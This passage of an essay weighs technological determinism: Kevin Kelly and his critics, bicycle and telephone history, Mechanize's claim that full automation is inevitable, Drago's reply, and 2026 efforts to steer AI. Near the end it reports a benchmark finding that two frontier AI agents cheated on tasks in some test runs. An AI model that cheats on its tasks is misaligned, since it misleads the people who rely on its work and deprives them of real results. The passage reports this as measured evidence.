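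Dvorak's superiority is not settled, though Morozov treats it as if it were. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged it in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. They found that the Navy had compared the layouts poorly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the tests. In a 1956 government study, typists who had retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who had received extra training. In ergonomic studies, Dvorak's advantage was only a few per cent.

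Liebowitz and Margolis weaken the claim that the market chose badly, but they do not show that QWERTY had to win. If several layouts work about equally well, quality can't explain why one took over, and its early lead becomes a more likely explanation. Kelly could accept this, because he regards keyboard layout as a detail. A case in which a company held back a whole kind of technology would be harder for him.

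Paul Duguid describes such a case in *Spin Cycle* (The Nation, 2011), a review of Kelly's book and *The Master Switch*, Tim Wu's history of communications companies. According to Wu, AT&T used its control of the American telephone network to hold back the answering machine and, with it, tape recording. It also resisted the phone jack, which let customers connect other companies' devices. German engineers developed the tape recorder anyway and showed one in Berlin in 1935, much as Kelly would expect. But AT&T could still affect when Americans got the technology and who was allowed to sell it to them. Even Boing Boing's admiring review, *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS*, says Kelly understates how monopolies distort technological progress.

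### Power and responsibility

Morozov's political objection is that talk of the technium protects businesses from criticism. Kelly writes that societies can change their legal, political and economic assumptions "to meet the ordained trajectories ahead". Morozov asks what happens if the trajectories turn out not to be ordained. Facebook was then trying to change what people regarded as private, and Morozov sees no reason to attribute this to a law of technology when the company could simply have been pursuing profit.

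Later events support him. In December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users had set as private. The US Federal Trade Commission brought charges, and under a settlement announced in 2011 Facebook had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Social networks kept growing under the new rule, so the old policy had not been a necessary part of them. But the rule was hard to enforce, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of breaking the settlement.

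Morozov also cites a 2007 study by the Swedish watchdog SwedWatch, which reported that some 50,000 people under 18 were mining cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo or Zambia. Manufacturers use cobalt in phone batteries partly because of battery chemistry, but whether children mine it depends on mine owners, buyers and governments.

Kelly judges progress by how much technology increases people's options, which makes such harms easy to miss. Morozov asks whose options increase, and gives the example of Kenyan police officers who can now take bribes by mobile phone, which makes it harder for anti-corruption authorities to catch them. David Banks similarly argues in *A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants* (The Society Pages, 2012) that average progress can hide the difference between a knowledge worker in Palo Alto and the factory workers in China who build iPads.

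Duguid thinks Kelly wants people to hand more decisions to autonomous machines, and he argues that whoever builds a machine remains responsible for what it does. When computers crash the stock market or drones kill civilians, nobody should be able to say that this is what technology wanted. Kelly's view that inventors are replaceable is a poor excuse for building a harmful machine, just as the presence of other thieves is a poor excuse for stealing. It does weaken the practical case for refusing to build something, because if someone else would build it anyway, one person's refusal may prevent nothing.

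In American Scientist, David Nye makes the most direct political charge against Kelly, whose argument is also challenged by Nye's historical counterexamples. Nye writes that anyone who believes technology forces inevitable progress will see "little point in" regulation or oversight. He also finds it contradictory that Kelly says the technium can now alter people more than people can alter it, yet expects people's choices to keep expanding.

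One reply to Nye is that a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Another is that regulation makes sense even for things nobody can prevent. Earthquakes are inevitable, but building codes save many lives. Kelly himself wants society to keep testing technologies and to redirect harmful ones, so he doesn't draw the conclusion Nye fears.

Beliefs about technology, unlike beliefs about earthquakes, can affect what happens. If legislators assume that a rule will fail, they may never pass it, and the technology will then spread as they expected. Its spread would not show that the rule would have failed, because nobody tried the rule.

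### How riders shaped the bicycle

Critics who say that society chooses its technologies usually mean that different social groups influence how they are designed, not that anyone votes on them. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated this in a 1984 study of the bicycle. In the 1870s, the most successful bicycle had pedals fixed to an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men enjoyed it because it was fast and daring. Many women and older men thought it dangerous, because a rider who hit an obstacle could fly over the handlebars, and women were also expected to ride in long skirts. Pinch and Bijker argue that the bicycle was in effect two different machines, and that designers had different problems to solve depending on which riders they listened to.

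The air-filled tyre shows how this worked. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind being shaken, thought it ridiculous until riders using it began to win, and then adopted it for speed. Pinch and Bijker date the emergence of the modern bicycle, with its low wheels, rear chain drive and air tyres, to the years from 1879 to 1898.

A determinist can explain much of this with mechanics. When the pedals turn the wheel directly, each turn moves the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference, or about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. With a chain that turns the rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel half that size covers the same distance. Once manufacturers could make good chains, riders no longer needed the big wheel to go fast, and the safer design had an advantage that did not come from any social group.

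Mechanics does not explain why designers worked on comfort and safety when many of their customers wanted speed. Riders' demands affected which problems engineers tackled first and how long the high-wheeled bicycle lasted, but some riders' demands counted more than others. Langdon Winner later objected that histories of this kind focus on influential groups and neglect people who had no say. To say that society chose the bicycle's design mostly means that makers responded to people who could afford to buy one.

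### Does leaving detail to choice answer the critics?

Kelly can accept almost all of these cases because he considers keyboards and social networks inevitable, but not QWERTY or Facebook's privacy policy. This distinction answers the charge that he leaves people no choice, but it also makes his thesis hard to test. Coyne argues that because Kelly calls only an invention's "conceptual essence" inevitable, no evidence could prove him wrong.

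Kelly's distinction between form and detail is hard to apply to parts of the bicycle's history. Some kind of pedalled vehicle counts as form, and the exact shape of the 1890s frame counts as detail. The more interesting claim is that the low-wheeled bicycle with a chain was bound to replace the high-wheeled one, and it is unclear which category that replacement belongs in.

Kelly's broad definition of technology causes a further problem. Morozov points out that when Kelly credits technology with reducing slavery, he includes law and education, but when he advises people to accept technology, he usually means devices. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between cheap laptops and more teachers, and calling both technology doesn't help it decide. Laws are also part of the technium, so if the technium tends to produce both a device and a law against it, we can't use that tendency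 to predict which will prevail.

Reviewers of *The Inevitable* found similar weaknesses, though they engaged less with the theory. The New York Journal of Books observed that Kelly's twelve forces are believable largely because much of what they describe was already happening. It also questioned his claim that access now matters more than ownership, since someone must still own what others access, and people may want to own things again if owners raise their prices. Tom Abeles, in Foresight International's *Is Resistance Futile?*, compared the book to a religious tract from inside the Silicon Valley bubble. He pointed to Bali, where water temples coordinated rice irrigation for over a thousand years until the planners of the Green Revolution, the campaign to spread high-yield crops, disrupted them. The example shows that newer technology can displace a system that works well, but it doesn't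 show that the displacement was avoidable.

Kelly made forecasts about particular technologies, such as driverless cars, and expected some of these forecasts to be wrong. A wrong forecast would count against his judgement about that technology, but not against his general theory.

Treating details as secondary is also risky because a seemingly minor design detail, such as whether a telephone has a jack, can affect which technologies spread next. While AT&T controlled what customers could attach to its network, other companies had little chance of selling them modems. In 1968 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could connect outside devices, which opened the market to independent manufacturers.

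## What the development of AI shows about steering it

### How Kelly's forecast turned out

Much of Kelly's forecast about AI came true within a decade. People now get AI over a network, and companies often pay for the amount they use, as he expected when he compared it to electricity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 100 million who used ChatGPT each week in 2023.

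So far, Kelly has been wrong about what kind of AI people would use. His essay against superintelligence claimed, in The New Atlantis's summary, that humans do not have general-purpose minds, "and neither will AIs". Yet in 2026 a single leading model can write software, translate contracts and prove theorems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. If engineers had to trade one ability against another as sharply as Kelly thought, a specialized system should have reached that score first.

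Kelly has conceded part of this. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, a 2026 essay on The Technium, he calls the frontier models "generalists hitting the average in the middle of the mainstream". He explains that the most reliable way to make AI smarter has been to make it bigger, which very few organizations can afford. His mistaken forecast also casts doubt on the list of long-run trends he derived it from.

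He still expects AI to specialize, but later. In another recent essay he imagines AI in fifty years as a swarm containing "thousands of species of minds", with no institution in control. He had also argued, in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), that a single commercial AI would come to contain dozens of kinds of artificial intelligence. If the parts of one general system count as separate minds, almost any outcome would fit his forecast of specialization.

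In his prediction about ownership, Kelly estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability halves every six or seven months. If that trend lasts another decade, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between about $100 and $700, so individuals could train a model as good as today's best. Large companies would also have much better models by then, so individuals would gain some independence from them without catching up.

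In the 2025 essay, written in November 2024, Kelly also argued that society had time to adapt. He thought organizations would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already had, and he could find only several hundred people who had lost jobs to it. But a count of lost jobs misses people who are never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported research that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers attribute the gap to missing hires rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

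### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Kelly thinks people can choose the details of a technology, but some people in the AI industry think they can choose much less. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and "in roughly the same way", whatever people choose now. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy.

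They begin by arguing that the choice between building AI tools that help workers and building agents that replace them is false, because agents will be so useful that somebody will build them. In their view, a company can only hasten the agents' arrival or wait for others to build them. Like Kelly, they rely largely on evidence such as simultaneous inventions and similarities between isolated civilizations, but they add an example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

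In February 2025, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours about a similar pattern. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, someone was likely to find the missing ideas. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives accident a larger role in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), where he suggests that early investment in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 in 1990, but better-funded researchers might have built useful smaller networks sooner.

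Barnett and colleagues then consider two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. For them the real test is a technology that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They also cite strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

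These answers narrow the essay's original claim. It now argues that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but cannot do without it altogether. The essay puts AI in this category because machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall behind. It adds that agents will eventually outcompete tools because they do not need a person for each job. A vacuum cleaner needs a worker in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

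The last step does not necessarily follow from the one before it. A country that refused all AI might well fall behind, but one could use AI widely and still reserve some decisions or jobs for people. Whether its rivals would then overtake it depends on how much the rule reduced output, which the essay does not estimate.

The essay also argues that full automation is desirable, because it could bring medical cures and great wealth. Earlier in 2025, however, Barnett had published a rough estimate of a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expects people to share in the new wealth by means other than wages, including redistribution.

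### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites but thinks people can choose which of the available technologies to develop first.

Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar power was once far more expensive than coal, but governments subsidized it because they were worried about the climate. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar power can now compete on price. Drago overstates the result when he says renewables produce close to half of all electricity. They supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, although they made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity.

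Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already accept that people can steer technologies that have substitutes, and that energy is one of these. Drago's better point is that fossil fuels had no good substitute until people paid to develop one, so whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on earlier choices. He hopes that AI which makes workers more productive can become a substitute for AI that replaces them, but admits he cannot guarantee this. He also thinks the opportunity may be brief, since people who lose their incomes can no longer pay for such tools.

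Drago also uses the AI industry as evidence. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and he says donors gave it a billion dollars without expecting a return. Donors pledged that much in 2015 but gave only about $130 million. Their money probably still made modern AI arrive sooner, which supports Drago on timing. It is weaker evidence on whether AI would have come at all, because Google and others were already working on it.

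His most serious charge is that Mechanize's argument is unfalsifiable. If people refuse a technology, the argument's defenders can say that it must have lacked a decisive advantage. That would be circular if the refusal were their only evidence, but Barnett and colleagues give independent reasons in the cases they discuss, such as the slow returns from cloning. To make the claim testable, they would have to say how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive, and say so before anyone knows whether people will refuse the technology.

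Drago also asks why a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable. This objection is weaker, because people can speed up something that would happen anyway, and Mechanize openly says that it wants to. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the kind of personal AI he recommends.

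### How competition limits choice

A determinist needs to explain why people cannot refuse a useful technology. Dafoe offered an explanation in a 2015 paper and restated it in the 80,000 Hours interview. Historians have an old saying that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it, and Dafoe argues that military and economic competition does. Once one group gains from adopting a technology, other groups must adopt it too or lose resources to the first. The fear of falling behind is often enough to make rivals adopt it, even without a war.

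How much pressure this creates depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start out equal and the first grows by 2% a year. If a technology lets the second grow by 3% a year, the second will be about 10% larger after ten years, a gap the first might accept. If the technology lets the second grow by 10% a year, it will be more than twice as large. This makes Mechanize's narrower claim more plausible than its broad one.

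Dafoe's main case is Japan's long neglect of firearms. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that Japan could keep this up partly because it was an island. A country on the Asian steppe would have felt threatened much sooner.

Dafoe thinks this also explains why scholars disagree. Those who study individual inventions see people arguing and making decisions, while those who study centuries see patterns that nobody chose. Both groups can be right, because a society may have real choices for decades before competition removes them.

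However, the mechanism works only when the technology benefits those who adopt it at the expense of those who do not, and when rivals cannot agree to hold back. It also explains why technologies spread once they exist, but not why anyone builds them.

### Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and cloning

Nuclear weapons meet these conditions better than almost any other technology, yet most countries that considered acquiring them do not have them. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the weapons today. Many of the others could rely on a nuclear-armed ally as a substitute for their own weapons. Nobody prevented nuclear weapons from existing, which Mechanize would expect, but governments did a great deal to limit who controls them.

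Governments also left some kinds of nuclear weapons unbuilt. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. These are weaker examples of restraint, since armies may have had little use for them.

The same doubt applies to much of the wider record. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many still need much more study. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also had a short range because of their batteries. But historians may overlook many cases of restraint, because unbuilt technologies leave few records.

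Nuclear power shows how much countries' choices can differ when they can bear the losses from refusing a technology. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes local opposition to nuclear power growing into national movements. It estimates that countries resisting nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in benefits and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. These losses are large, but they were unlikely to threaten any country's independence.

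*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) names two other technologies that the group studied, human challenge trials and geoengineering. Geoengineering is a harder case for Mechanize because the possible gains are so large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a global benefit of roughly a thousand times as much by the middle of the century. Large countries have held back, partly because most climate scientists oppose the research needed to assess the risks. Dafoe's mechanism helps explain why they can hold back. A cooler climate would benefit countries that had not paid for it, so a country that refuses does not fall behind one that acts.

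Human cloning is a less informative example. Scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is confirmed to have cloned a person, although Kelly predicted in 2011 that nobody could stop it. The New Atlantis's *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning, reports overwhelming disapproval in opinion polls and from both American parties. But there has also been little demand. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that no one has "really suggested any good reason for doing it". A ban on something few people want is poor evidence about whether governments could stop something that companies and armies want badly.

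AI is closer to that second situation. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and earned nothing during that time, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and several of them compete.

### Similar ability, different behaviour

Competition may push companies towards equally capable models without making the models behave alike. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on an index that combines many benchmarks. But when Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios, Fable cheated in 4.1% of runs and Astra in 0.8%.

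In Kelly's terms, the general ability would be form and the tendency to cheat would be detail, though a customer who gives an agent access to company accounts might care more about the detail. The difference in cheating rates suggests that developers can influence how a model behaves without giving up much ability. But either company may not have chosen its rate deliberately, since differences in training could have had effects that nobody intended.

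The similar scores are even weaker evidence that this level of ability was inevitable, because the two companies are not independent inventors. They hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers and use many of the same methods.

### Attempts to steer AI in 2026

One way to steer AI is to develop safeguards before the dangers they address appear, a strategy known as differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. He supports doing this for AI but thinks it is hard, because it requires finding two workable paths, predicting where each will lead and choosing work that the market would not soon have funded anyway. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots more useful. He suggests that without the safety researchers, companies might have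 developed it about two years later.

Another approach is to limit how capable AI may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for AI companies to agree on a series of limits. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. If every serious competitor joined and could check on the others, a company could hold back without losing ground to them.

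The companies would also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore change how companies build AI without slowing its development much.

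Kaplan also reported that most Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Laws that identify powerful models by the computing used to train them may therefore miss some. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governments could still try to limit access to chips, since computing power is, in Kaplan's view, perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

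The US Congress has not yet passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

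Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best score would rise by about 21 points before those measures took effect. That is about four times the gap between Fable 5.2 and the previous record holder.
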